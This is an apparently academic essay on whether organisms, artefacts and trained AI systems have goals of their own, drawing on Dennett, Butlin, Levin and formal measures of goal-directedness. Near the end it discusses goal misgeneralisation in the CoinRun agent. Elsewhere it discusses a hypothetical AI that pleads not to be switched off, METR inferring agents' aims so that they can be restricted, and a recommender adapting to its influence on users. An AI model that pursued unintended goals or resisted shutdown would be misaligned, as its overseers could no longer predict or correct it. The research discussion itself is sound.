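The models do better on asymmetry. A model does nothing until it receives a prompt, but everything it writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next, so it partly sets the conditions it responds to. Developers build "agents" by giving a model extra memory, tools such as a web browser, ways to plan and check its work, and sometimes other models to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions make a model less purely reactive, but deny that they give it individuality or norms.

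They recognise that their conclusion depends on the definition of agency. They grant that a language model can easily count as an agent on a computational view, which treats thinking as drawing inferences from representations of the world. Their case is strong if an agent's norms have to come from maintaining itself. But someone who doubts that self-maintenance produces norms even in bacteria has no reason to deny that a machine is an agent just because it doesn't maintain itself.

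### Jaeger's case and two restatements from 2026

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, would drop the term "AI agent". He argues that an algorithm always acts on behalf of a person or organisation, which supplies its instructions, objectives and data. Training on huge datasets can hide this because nobody writes the objective out as a list of tasks, but he thinks the objective still comes from outside.

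Jaeger's more distinctive argument is that hardware and software are inseparable in a cell, whereas engineers deliberately keep them apart so that one computer can run many programs. One reason is what Pattee called semantic closure. Another is that the enzymes that read the genes fold into working shapes only in conditions that the whole cell maintains, so nobody could extract the cell's "program" and run it elsewhere. Jaeger thinks a robot body makes no difference as long as an ordinary digital computer controls it.

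He adds that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and misleading and they must work out what their problems are, whereas an algorithm operates in a "small world", where its instructions and data have already defined everything.

The separation of hardware and software supports the argument from stakes. If a computer breaks, its owner can run the same program on another one, so the program need not lose anything. It is less clear that the separation by itself rules out goals. A running program is also a physical process, and Jaeger still has to explain why a process must be impossible to copy to have a goal.

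Jaeger accepts that computers can simulate systems that produce themselves, although he thinks such simulations must leave something out. He also predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory. Whatever came out of that laboratory would have makers too, so his objection seems to be to how computers are organised, not to the fact that somebody designed them.

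He also concludes that algorithms will never surpass people in general intelligence, but the lack of intrinsic goals does not establish this. A chess program can beat every human player whether or not it has any goal of its own.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, restate the argument from origin more carefully. They separate the question of whether a system evaluates its own behaviour from the question of whether the standards it uses are its own. The answers can differ, as with an apprentice who judges her own work all day by standards that her teacher set. Rafiee and Sutton say that language models do neither, because the models imitate human text and depend on outside signals to evaluate what they produce. (They think that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through reward, comes closer to the way organisms learn.)

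Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, argue from how a thing is produced to whether it has anything at stake. They imagine that there is only enough power to run either an AI that says it is conscious and begs to stay on or the incubator of a premature baby. They would unplug the AI, and they hold that this would not harm it. In their view, consciousness is fundamental to reality, a living body that produces itself is the necessary physical sign of a conscious subject, and the AI only mimics such a subject.

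Most people would save the baby, but they can do so without accepting this metaphysics. The theory identifies consciousness with undergoing the process of life, so it seems to imply that a person in dreamless sleep is conscious, and that a bacterium is too. Anyone who rejects that result needs another reason to be sure that the AI has nothing at stake.

### Designed organisms and bred crops

In *Organism and artifact*, Holm (2013) discusses hypothetical living things that came from intelligent design rather than from natural selection or, like Swampman, a cosmic accident. He calls them "Paley organisms", after William Paley, the theologian who compared organisms to a watch and inferred that they had a maker. Holm argues that history-based theories of function cannot deal with them adequately.

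The plastic-eating bacterium shows why. Like Swampman's heart, its parts have no functions on the selected-effects account, though its descendants' parts could acquire some. We could say its parts have the functions its designers gave them, but the enzyme that digests plastic might do what they wanted while slowly poisoning the cell. Something would then be going wrong for the bacterium. If natural bacteria have a standard of their own, this one seems to have it too, and it can conflict with what its designers wanted.

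Bred crops are a less exotic example. The ears of wild wheat break apart when ripe and scatter their grain. Early farmers, largely without intending it, favoured plants whose ears held together, and modern wheat depends on people to sow it. Breeders have since shaped the plant much more deliberately. But a wheat plant still closes the pores in its leaves during a drought, which saves water. If a wild grass does this for its own sake, it would be strange to say that wheat does it only for the farmer's sake.

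### Dennett's survival machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued against the argument from origin in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987). He asks us to imagine someone who wants to survive in a hibernation capsule until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. Nobody can foresee every danger for four hundred years, so the robot has to make plans that its builder never thought of.

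According to the argument from origin, the robot's goals are really the builder's. But Dennett took from the biologist Richard Dawkins the idea that animals, including people, are survival machines for their genes. On this view, our purposes derive from natural selection much as the robot's derive from its builder. If a derived purpose can't be a thing's own, people have no purposes of their own either.

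An obvious objection is that an engineer has purposes to pass on, while natural selection has none. Selection may have caused us to have our goals, but they were never anyone else's, whereas a designed thing's goals might really be its engineer's.

This difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should matter so much. Suppose an engineer builds one robot and a mindless process happens to produce another exactly like it. On this view, the second robot could have goals of its own, but the first could not, simply because a mind was involved in making it.

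Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, makes a related criticism of attempts to explain organisms by comparing them with machines. Artefacts get their purposes from agents, so they cannot explain how agents came to exist. This seems right about the order of explanation, but it doesn't rule out one agent making another, as parents do.

The argument from origin works for the thermostat. The right setting is 20 degrees only because somebody wants the room at that temperature, so the standard depends entirely on that person. But a thing whose standard has another source keeps that standard even if it has a designer. Bich's definition of extrinsic purpose doesn't mention designers. It says that a system's purpose is extrinsic if it is distinct from the conditions for the system's own existence. That describes the thermostat, but it doesn't describe everything that the plastic-eating bacterium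 does.

### Production and stakes

The arguments from production and stakes do not depend on who made a thing, so these examples do not refute them. However, each argument has problems on its own.

A thing doesn't have to make all of its own parts to have goals of its own. A person with an artificial heart relies on a part made in a factory, and her goals are still hers. Someone could reply that she makes most of her other parts, but then production is a matter of degree, and we need to know why it matters to having goals. The usual answer is that a thing that must keep rebuilding itself has something to lose, so the argument from production relies on the argument from stakes.

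A thing doesn't have goals of its own just because its existence depends on success. An engineer could fit a thermostat with a small explosive that destroys it whenever the room falls below 15 degrees. The thermostat would then last only as long as it worked, but it wouldn't have acquired a goal of its own. The engineer added the explosive from outside, and could just as easily have made it go off whenever the room was warm. By contrast, a cell's own enzymes maintain its membrane. When they stop, the membrane decays, and the loss belongs to the cell because the cell was producing what it lost.

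Together, the two arguments give good reason to think that present language models lack the kind of goal a bacterium has. They do not show that every machine must lack it, since a machine that repaired itself might meet both requirements. They also face Corti's objection that mutual dependence explains what a system needs to last, but not why it ought to last. If he is right, a bacterium may have no better claim to goals of its own than a machine does.

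### From goals to interests

Whether a designed thing can have goals of its own may affect whether we owe it anything. Biocentrists hold that all living things deserve moral consideration, including plants and bacteria that feel nothing. In *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology* (2012), Holm describes their central claim that such organisms have interests that do not derive from anyone else's, because they have goals, such as survival and reproduction, that things can help or hinder. Water helps an oak to survive, so water is in the oak's interest.

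Biocentrists usually deny that artefacts have interests like this. Basl, in *Nothing good will come from giving up on aetiological accounts of teleology*, calls the supposed difference "a central dogma of environmental ethics". In 2013 Basl and Ronald Sandler argued that it is hard to maintain. With an oak and a can opener as examples, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An oak has a good of its own because its parts have ends. Its leaves, for instance, are for catching light.
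2. The leaves have this end because of their selection history. Oaks have leaves because earlier leaves caught light.
3. Artefacts have a selection history too. Manufacturers go on making can openers with a certain blade because earlier blades of that shape cut well.
4. So if selection history gives the oak a good of its own, it gives the can opener one.

Rust would then be bad for the can opener in the way that drought is bad for the oak. A biocentrist may object that the can opener's history depends on what people want, but the same is true of wheat, which biocentrists think has a good of its own.

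One option is to accept that a can opener has a good of its own, a conclusion that Basl and Sandler regard as a drawback of their view. This may be less absurd than it sounds, because a can opener could have a good that nobody has any reason to promote. But then an oak's good gives us no reason to protect the oak either, unless we can point to some further difference between the oak and the can opener.

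We could also deny that selection history gives even the oak a good of its own. Holm's distinction between what a part is supposed to do and what is in the organism's interest supports this. When a salmon spawns, its sex organs do what they are supposed to do, but the fish dies. We could instead base the oak's good on self-maintenance. The designed bacterium would then have a good too, as would any machine that maintained itself in the same way, but the can opener would not. Or we could say that plants have functions but no good, and give up biocentrism.

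The remaining option is to hold that a thing's good counts morally only if the thing is sentient, meaning that it can feel. Oaks and can openers may then both have a good in some thin sense, but neither has a moral claim on us. People who want to protect forests would have to base their case on the animals that live in them or on what forests mean to human beings.

This last option seems the most plausible, since it explains why a dog's toothache matters in a way that a rusty blade does not. It also implies that a machine could have goals of its own without having moral status, and that a machine that could suffer would have moral status even if an engineer had chosen all its goals.

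## Attributing goals from behaviour alone

Dennett's survival machine was part of a more general view that a system has a goal if treating it as having that goal is a good way to predict what it will do. On this view, the system does not need to make its own parts, descend from anything or have something to lose. If he is right, much of the dispute over whether a robot's goals are really its own is irrelevant.

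### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a chess program's next move. From the physical stance, we work it out from the electrical state of the computer's chips. From the design stance, we work it out from how the program is meant to work, assuming that it works that way. From the intentional stance, we assume that the program wants to win, knows the position and will choose a good move. If only one move saves its queen, we can predict that move without knowing about the chips or the code.

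Saying that a rock wants to reach the bottom of a hill adds nothing to what we can predict more easily from the slope. Similarly, Dung argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) that saying a pocket calculator has the goal of getting sums right does not help us predict or explain anything, because it does not keep seeking out any state.

Dennett denied that this makes goals a fiction. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone. They would still miss that he would have bought the same shares by phone or by letter. Such a pattern exists whether or not an observer chooses to look for it.

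### Levin's continuum

The biologist Michael Levin thinks goals come in degrees, with no sharp line between things that have them and things that don't. He ranks systems by the least invasive way of changing what they do. To change a mechanical clock, someone has to rebuild part of it. A thermostat needs only a new setting, a dog can learn from rewards, and a person may respond to a good argument.

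Levin puts living tissues on the same scale. He and his colleagues disrupted tadpoles' faces so that the eyes and jaws began in the wrong places. The organs often moved along unusual paths until the face was largely normal. This looks like the plasticity that Nagel described.

He extends the scale down to networks of genes that switch each other on and off. In computer models of such networks, Levin's group found some that they could condition as Pavlov conditioned his dogs. At first one chemical switched on a response and a second did not. After the model had received the two together, the second chemical could switch on the response by itself.

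This suggests that doctors might one day change what a gene network does by training it with drugs instead of editing the genes. It is weaker evidence that the network has a goal, because a conditioned network keeps a trace of its past but need not be heading for any particular state.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, apply Levin's approach to AI systems. They think its main value is methodological, because it encourages researchers to map what different systems can do without first deciding which have minds. That seems sensible, but to say that one system is more goal-directed than another, we need a way to measure goal-directedness.

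### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. Given a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible outcome, the score is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues that utility than by assuming that it chooses at random.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, equally often, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The calculation goes like this:

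1. Imagine a range of mice that pursue the cheese more or less reliably and are otherwise as random as possible. A number β sets how reliable each one is, and its chance of moving towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β).
2. Find the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one. Here β is log 2, which gives a chance of 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 0.8.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to what the real mouse does. This is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50.
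4. Subtract the same quantity for a model that guesses at random, which is log 0.5, or about −0.69.

The mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. In this example the score is the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's movement, in different units, and reversing the movement does not change it. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could add a minus sign to the score of systems that do worse than chance.

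They also tested the measure on a simulated agent that has to reach a goal on a windy grid without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area, an agent that played perfectly scored lower for pursuing it, because success was easier and so was weaker evidence of aiming at anything. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal fitted its behaviour better than the one the researchers had given it.

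It is also hard to tell means from ends by behaviour alone. Suppose the only connection between a mouse's movements and whether it gets cheese is a lever it can press. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse must then score at least as high for pursuing the lever as for pursuing the cheese.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes we measure. Anything that behaves completely predictably gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. In this sense, a language model could be aiming at whatever text it produces. A system can also score low because nobody measured the outcome it was pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence of goal-directedness, and a low score as a lack of evidence.

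### Allowing for ability and belief

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the measure cannot detect a search for something that isn't there. In a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering about both score 0. Scheffler's dog, which digs for a bone that someone has taken away, would score 0 for the same reason. The objection seems less damaging if the score is only evidence of a goal, since we could test the dog in a garden that does contain a bone. But it still shows that having a goal is different from getting a high score in a particular place.

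They also ask how finely we should describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat. We could rule out some of these descriptions by putting different foods in the maze, but others will always fit everything the mouse has done, as was true of the frog that snaps at flies.

Rajcic and Søgaard think that adding a second mouse makes goals harder to infer from behaviour. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead its rival. To tell which, we have to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

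Later work tries to separate having a goal from being able to reach it. Tom Everitt and colleagues test an agent's abilities in controlled tasks, calculate the best it could achieve with them, and compare this with what it actually does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Everitt's team found that goal-directedness in language models differs measurably from performance. A model can therefore fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not fully use the ability it has.

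An agent may also be mistaken about its surroundings. A mouse that wrongly remembers cheese on the left will go left, and from outside it may seem not to want the cheese on the right. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* proposes judging an agent's behaviour against its internal beliefs as well as against the facts. This helps explain the mouse's choice, but it requires looking inside the agent, so it no longer relies on behaviour alone.

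Inferring goals from behaviour may require many assumptions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that infers a simulated agent's desires, beliefs and goal from its path. The system chooses among 6 kinds of desire and 24 places, and assumes that agents take nearly the shortest route to their goals. The researchers could check its answers only because they had built the simulation and knew what each agent wanted.

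### Reversing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit fits this definition because it would set different prices if its customers cared more about cost. The definition also explains why nobody thinks a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is trying to stop the water. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

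We can try this on a thermostat that switches on a heater whenever the room is below 20 degrees. On a cold day the room would settle at 14 degrees without heating, and the heater warms it by 6 degrees. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler of the same strength. The room is at 14 degrees, so the thermostat switches the cooler on, and the temperature falls to 8. The thermostat should now switch the cooler on only when the room is above 20 degrees, but it still does so whenever the room is below 20, however cold the room gets.

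The thermostat is therefore not an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have given it the opposite rule, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat programs trained by reward the same way, because the training process would have produced a different program if actions had had different effects, but the finished program generally won't adapt.

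*E. coli* seems to be in the same position as the thermostat. Suppose a mutation made phosphorylated CheY prolong the cell's runs instead of causing tumbles. The cell would tend to swim away from food and could not correct this, although natural selection might correct it over many generations. So the agent would be the bacterium together with its evolutionary history. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, by contrast, thought that a single bacterium swimming towards food met all their conditions.

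An engineer could also build a thermostat that passes the test by checking whether switching on makes the room warmer and reversing its rule if it doesn't. A language model in charge of the heater might pass too, if someone told it about the swap. But 20 degrees would still be the right temperature only because the owner wanted it. The test shows that a system adapts its means to an end, but not that the end is its own.

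The test can also help separate means from ends. In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right and reaches the side it chose 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the ice changes so that the mouse gets to its chosen side only 25 per cent of the time, choosing right gives a 0.30 probability of getting cheese and choosing left gives 0.70. A mouse that learns about the change should switch to left. If the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice once its chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, its position was only a means to the cheese.

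Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments like these can identify agents and their goals, but only under strong assumptions. For instance, the agent must always make the best choice and find out about each change. The result also depends on what the researcher includes in the model. If the model leaves out the cheese, the method will identify the mouse's position as its goal.

### The regulator theorem

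In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original proof covers only some regulators, and that many simple robots do their jobs with no apparent model. They prove instead that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and acting on them.

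Their method has three steps:

1. The observer chooses a "good set" of states in which the regulator counts as succeeding.
2. The observer looks for a group of states within the good set that the regulator and its environment, once in the group, never leave. If there is such a group, the regulator is a good one. Each state in the group pairs a state of the regulator with a state of the environment.
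3. For each state of the regulator, the observer lists the environmental states that occur with it in that group. The regulator "believes" that the environment is in one of these states.

Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heating off at 21 degrees and on at 19. Starting at 19 degrees with the heating on, the room warms to 20 and then 21, the heating goes off, and the room cools to 20 and then 19. If the good set is all temperatures from 19 to 25 degrees, the thermostat is a good regulator. While the heating is on, we can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and while the heating is off, as believing that the room is at 20 or 21.

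Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs assigned in this way always change consistently with what the regulator senses, and that the regulator always "believes" its goal is satisfied. The same is true of an organism that regulates its own temperature.

The beliefs may be trivial. The theorem covers a doorstop, whose "belief" about the door never changes because it has only one state, as well as a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Only the detective's beliefs help to explain how the job gets done.

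The theorem does not determine the goal. Our thermostat would be an equally good regulator if the good set were 19 to 21 degrees, or any temperature above freezing. Virgo and colleagues accept that the good set comes from an observer, who might be a robot's designer or a biologist with a hypothesis about an organism's evolution. But like Dennett, they think the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

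They suggest that defining the good set as all the states in which the system still exists might remove the observer. This would bring back self-maintenance as the standard, along with one of its problems. A snowman in a freezer also stays in such states, so it would be a good regulator with a trivial model, like the doorstop.

### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the observer cannot be removed. They start from the conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed, which they divide into four. They claim that we can apply each one only after making a choice that is in some way arbitrary:

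- **Individuality.** We have to decide where the agent ends. If a person is using a stick to feel their way, the stick could be part of the agent or part of its surroundings.
- **Source of action.** Whether a system originates its actions depends on which causes we include in our model, as Kenton and colleagues found.
- **Goals.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that values every outcome equally fits any behaviour at all.
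- **Adaptivity.** A program that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if we look at how its output changes with its input, but not if we look at its rule, which never changes.

Abel and colleagues call this set of choices a frame of reference and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one. They say their argument is so far philosophical, since they have not yet defined frames mathematically or proved the claim.

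An answer can depend on a frame without being subjective. London's population depends on where we draw the city's boundary, but once we have drawn it, there is a correct number. Weber made a similar point about functions. Dependence on a frame is a problem for observer-independent goals only if nothing in the world makes one frame better than another.

That may be true of some computer programs. Abel and colleagues describe a learning program that uses a neural network. We could draw the agent's boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers, and it is hard to see why either should be the real agent.

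A cell is different because it makes its own membrane. Abel and colleagues restate the individuality condition as the requirement that an agent have a boundary. They leave out the requirement that the agent draw that boundary by its own activity, which was supposed to answer their objection. Their claim about the source of action is harder to answer, since Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde admitted that the condition on the source of action depends partly on how someone builds the model.

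Many goals fit the same behaviour, which is a serious problem for anyone who attributes goals from behaviour alone. But the organisational and selected-effects accounts also rely on other facts. A rolling rock has no goal on the organisational account because it does not maintain itself, and none on the selected-effects account because its rolling has no history of selection.

Frame-dependence therefore seems to defeat a way of measuring goals, but it leaves open whether some goals are independent of observers. The other accounts may still fail for different reasons. For example, Corti's objection that no "ought" follows from self-maintenance would apply even if everyone agreed on a frame.

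### Dung's five dimensions

Dung accepts that Dennett's test is enough for a minimal kind of goal, and adds that such goals are objective patterns in behaviour, not something that exists only for an interpreter. But he thinks that there is much more to agency, and describes it along five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures | Example with at least a little |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking some states and avoiding others | A chess program |
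| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and learning | A program that learns to play games |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | A robot that pursues goals |
| Planning | Learning to do things now for the sake of later results | A scrub jay |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons and reflecting on them | A human |

This avoids having to say whether one system has more agency than another overall. A paralysed person who can move only their eyes can plan and reflect but has little efficacy, while a bacterium can affect its surroundings but cannot plan. Dung rated language models as having no efficacy because they only produce text, though he allowed that models with additions could differ. Many models now use tools that act on other computer systems.

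The five dimensions describe a system's pursuit of goals better than a single score would, though they are less helpful for deciding whose goals those are. Dung gives some weight to where goals come from, since he counts a system as more autonomous if it can develop goals that its designer did not intend. But none of the dimensions measures what a system has at stake. A game-playing program can score higher than a bacterium on planning and still lose nothing when someone switches it off.

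### What we can infer from a goal

A ship's captain who sees a torpedo turn to follow his ship should treat it as aiming at the ship. As with Rosenblueth and Wiener's pursuing car, he does not need to know whether the torpedo has a purpose of its own. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated agents run by OpenAI and inferred their aims from their behaviour and written reasoning. Such an inference can be a good reason to restrict a system before anyone has settled whether its goals are its own.

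Kenton and colleagues give an example of how the formal methods could help with such precautions. Suppose engineers worry that a system for recommending videos will push people towards extreme views because people with extreme views are easier to predict. To prevent this, they train it to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. If the user model comes from data on past clicks, a change in how videos influence people will still change the predictions, and so what the system recommends. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people, which is a reason for caution even if nobody would say it wants to change their views.

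Predictions based on goals inferred from behaviour are less reliable in new conditions, because two goals that both fit a system's past behaviour may lead to different actions later. Researchers call one version of this problem goal misgeneralisation. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing a system's circumstances might show which goal still predicts its behaviour.

Even with better predictions, we still could not tell when a system is malfunctioning. A measure based on behaviour would score the animal with the brain injury as highly for maintaining its raised temperature as it would score a healthy animal for maintaining a normal one. We can identify the fault from the design stance, but only if we already know what the animal's temperature control is for.

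If a torpedo turns round and follows the submarine that fired it, the crew can best predict its path by assuming that it is aiming at them, and they should act on that prediction. But they can't tell from its path alone whether it has malfunctioned or whether someone has sabotaged it and it is now doing what the saboteur wanted.

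## Goals produced by training

An engineer decides what will make a torpedo turn, but nobody decides in this way how a large neural network will respond to each input. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. If training is a kind of selection, a trained network could have functions for the same reason that hearts do on the selected-effects account. Its training history might then show which of its actions are failures, even when its behaviour does not.

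### What training keeps, and why

In supervised learning, every example comes with the correct answer. AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, learned as follows:

1. The network receives a photograph, say of a panda, and gives each category a probability.
2. The training program compares these probabilities with the correct label.
3. It works out, for each weight, whether a small increase or a small decrease would have made "panda" more probable, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. This method is called gradient descent.
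4. It repeats the process with the next photograph.

Training varies the weights and tends to keep combinations that lead to correct labels. For example, a pattern of activity that occurs when the network receives pictures of pandas comes to cause the answer "panda", and persists because that answer matched the label.

In reinforcement learning there are no correct answers to copy. After each action the system receives only a number, the reward, and its action affects what it meets next. One common method, Q-learning, stores an estimate of how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. DQN, a system from 2015, used this method to play Atari video games, with the game score as its reward. After each action, the system calculates an error:

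error = reward + γ × (best estimate in the new situation) − (old estimate)

The number γ is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the system corrects its old estimate by half the error each time. In a simple game, the left door gives 1 point and ends the game. The right door gives no points but leads to a room with a chest, and opening the chest gives 10 points and ends the game. All the estimates start at 0.

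- **First visit.** Going right produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so nothing changes. Opening the chest produces an error of 10, and the estimate for opening it rises to 5.
- **Second visit.** Going right now produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for going right rises to 2.25.

The left door can never be worth more than 1, so the system now prefers the right door. Going through the right door has never earned it a point, but the preference persists because of what that door leads to.

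Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that both kinds of learning resemble natural selection closely enough to produce functions. In a population, traits spread because of their effects on reproduction. In a learning system, features persist because their effects bring the right feedback. He admits the analogy is imperfect. Gradient descent calculates which change would help, whereas evolution tries variants and discards most of them. There is also usually only one network, with no competitors.

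These differences would matter to Garson, who requires a population of competing items, but Dretske and Shea allow that learning can create functions without one. The important thing seems to be that a feature is there because of what it does, and this is true of AlexNet's panda pattern. AlexNet also warms the chips it runs on, but training did not preserve any weights for doing that. If someone damaged the network so that it stopped recognising pandas, we could still say what the damaged part was for.

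### Butlin's line between functions and goals

AlexNet's functions do not give it a goal, any more than pumping gives the heart one. Butlin uses AlexNet to criticise Dretske's account of agency, on which a system acts if it has learned to respond to something through an internal state that indicates it. AlexNet has learned to do this with pandas, but it does not seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin therefore proposes that an entity is an agent if and only if:

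1. a process involving learning has shaped at least some of its responses to different inputs, and
2. this process uses information about how outputs change later inputs, and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

Our game-player meets both conditions, because it learned to choose the right door for the sake of the chest. AlexNet cannot learn anything similar, because calling a photograph a panda does not affect which photograph comes next. Butlin thinks this explains why functions belong to parts while goals belong to whole systems, since it is the whole system that interacts with its surroundings over an episode.

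His proposal gives clear answers in several less obvious cases:

| System | Is it an agent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Generally not | Its choices do not change the situation it faces next |
| A program that plans a route using a map its programmer supplied | No | It has not learned anything |
| A reinforcement learner whose training has ended | Yes | Its training still explains what it does |
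| A network trained to copy a reinforcement learner's moves | No | It learned to match the moves, not to get the reward |

The copying network is the most controversial case because it might behave exactly like the original. Butlin accepts that two systems can behave alike when only one is an agent, and he says the same of Swampman. But the original and the copy differ in what counts as a failure. If the original has a bad habit of walking past an easy chest, it misses a reward that its training served to increase, whereas the copy does exactly what its training selected for when it walks past the same chest.

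*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) offers a different test, which is whether a system can model the outcomes of different possible actions. This seems to favour the route planner over a simple Q-learner, which stores estimates of reward but does not predict what it will encounter next. Butlin (2023) also thinks prediction matters, though for a richer kind of agency, and argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners that search ahead with a model of their environment can act for reasons.

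### Language models on both sides of the line

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model receives part of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training makes the actual next word more probable. The passage continues as written whatever the model predicts, so the model's outputs don't affect its later inputs during this training. Butlin concluded in 2022 that models trained only in this way are not agents. When people use such a model, its outputs do affect its later inputs, but it has never learned to make use of this.

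Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the model's answers, a second network is trained to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second network. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming.

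In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada gives the example of a puzzle that asks how many sisters Martin has if his sister Julia has two sisters and one brother. A model that begins by writing that there are three girls in the family is more likely to finish with the right answer. If training rewards only the final answer, it will reinforce that first line because the line helps the model reach the right answer. A model that runs a computer program, reads the error message and fixes the fault is an even clearer case, because the message comes from outside the model and depends on what the model did.

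Many current language models are therefore agents by Butlin's test, at least when they do what reinforcement has taught them. But text prediction and reinforcement have both shaped the same network, so his distinction no longer separates two kinds of system. Butlin says a reinforcement learner becomes an agent gradually, as its learning comes to explain more of its outputs. A chatbot may have learned grammar mostly from text prediction and learned to test code mostly from reinforcement. Testing code could then be an action in his sense, but putting a verb in the right place would not be.

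Developers also train small models to copy the answers of larger ones. Such a model is like the network that copies a reinforcement learner's moves, so on Butlin's view it isn't an agent, even if it solves the same problems in the same way. A short round of reinforcement could make it an agent with little visible change. This complicates the simple question of whether chatbots have goals, but it is less of a problem if we only want to know what a particular habit is for.

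### The coin at the end of the level

Even if reinforcement gives a system a goal, it may not be obvious which goal. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the far right, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. It ignored the coin much less often if the coin had been placed randomly in even a small share of the training levels.

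We could say that the agent failed to get the coin, or that it succeeded in reaching the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and reaching the end always went together, much as flies and small dark moving things did for the frog. Millikan's approach to the frog suggests that the agent failed. The game rewarded only getting the coin, so running right persisted because it led to the coin. Neander's approach suggests that the agent did its job, because the most basic thing it did to get the coin was to run right, and it did that well.

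These answers are compatible if, as with the frog, we judge the parts separately from the result. The agent's parts all worked, but its running did not have the effect that led training to preserve it. A measure based only on behaviour in the new levels would favour the end of the level as the agent's goal. That goal better predicts where the agent will run next, but its training history is a better basis for judging whether something has gone wrong.

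A frog that keeps swallowing pellets will starve, but the agent loses nothing by missing the coin, because its training is over and no reward or penalty can change its weights. The coin mattered only because the researchers rewarded it, and they could have rewarded reaching the end wall instead. A supporter of the organisational account can therefore agree that the agent failed by the standard of its training but deny that this standard was the agent's own.

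Researchers have since looked for ways to train agents towards the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek et al., 2025) examines one method in simple grid worlds. If few training levels distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one, an agent can do badly on those levels and still do well on average. Agents pursued the wrong goal less often when training concentrated on levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible result, but this did not always solve the problem.

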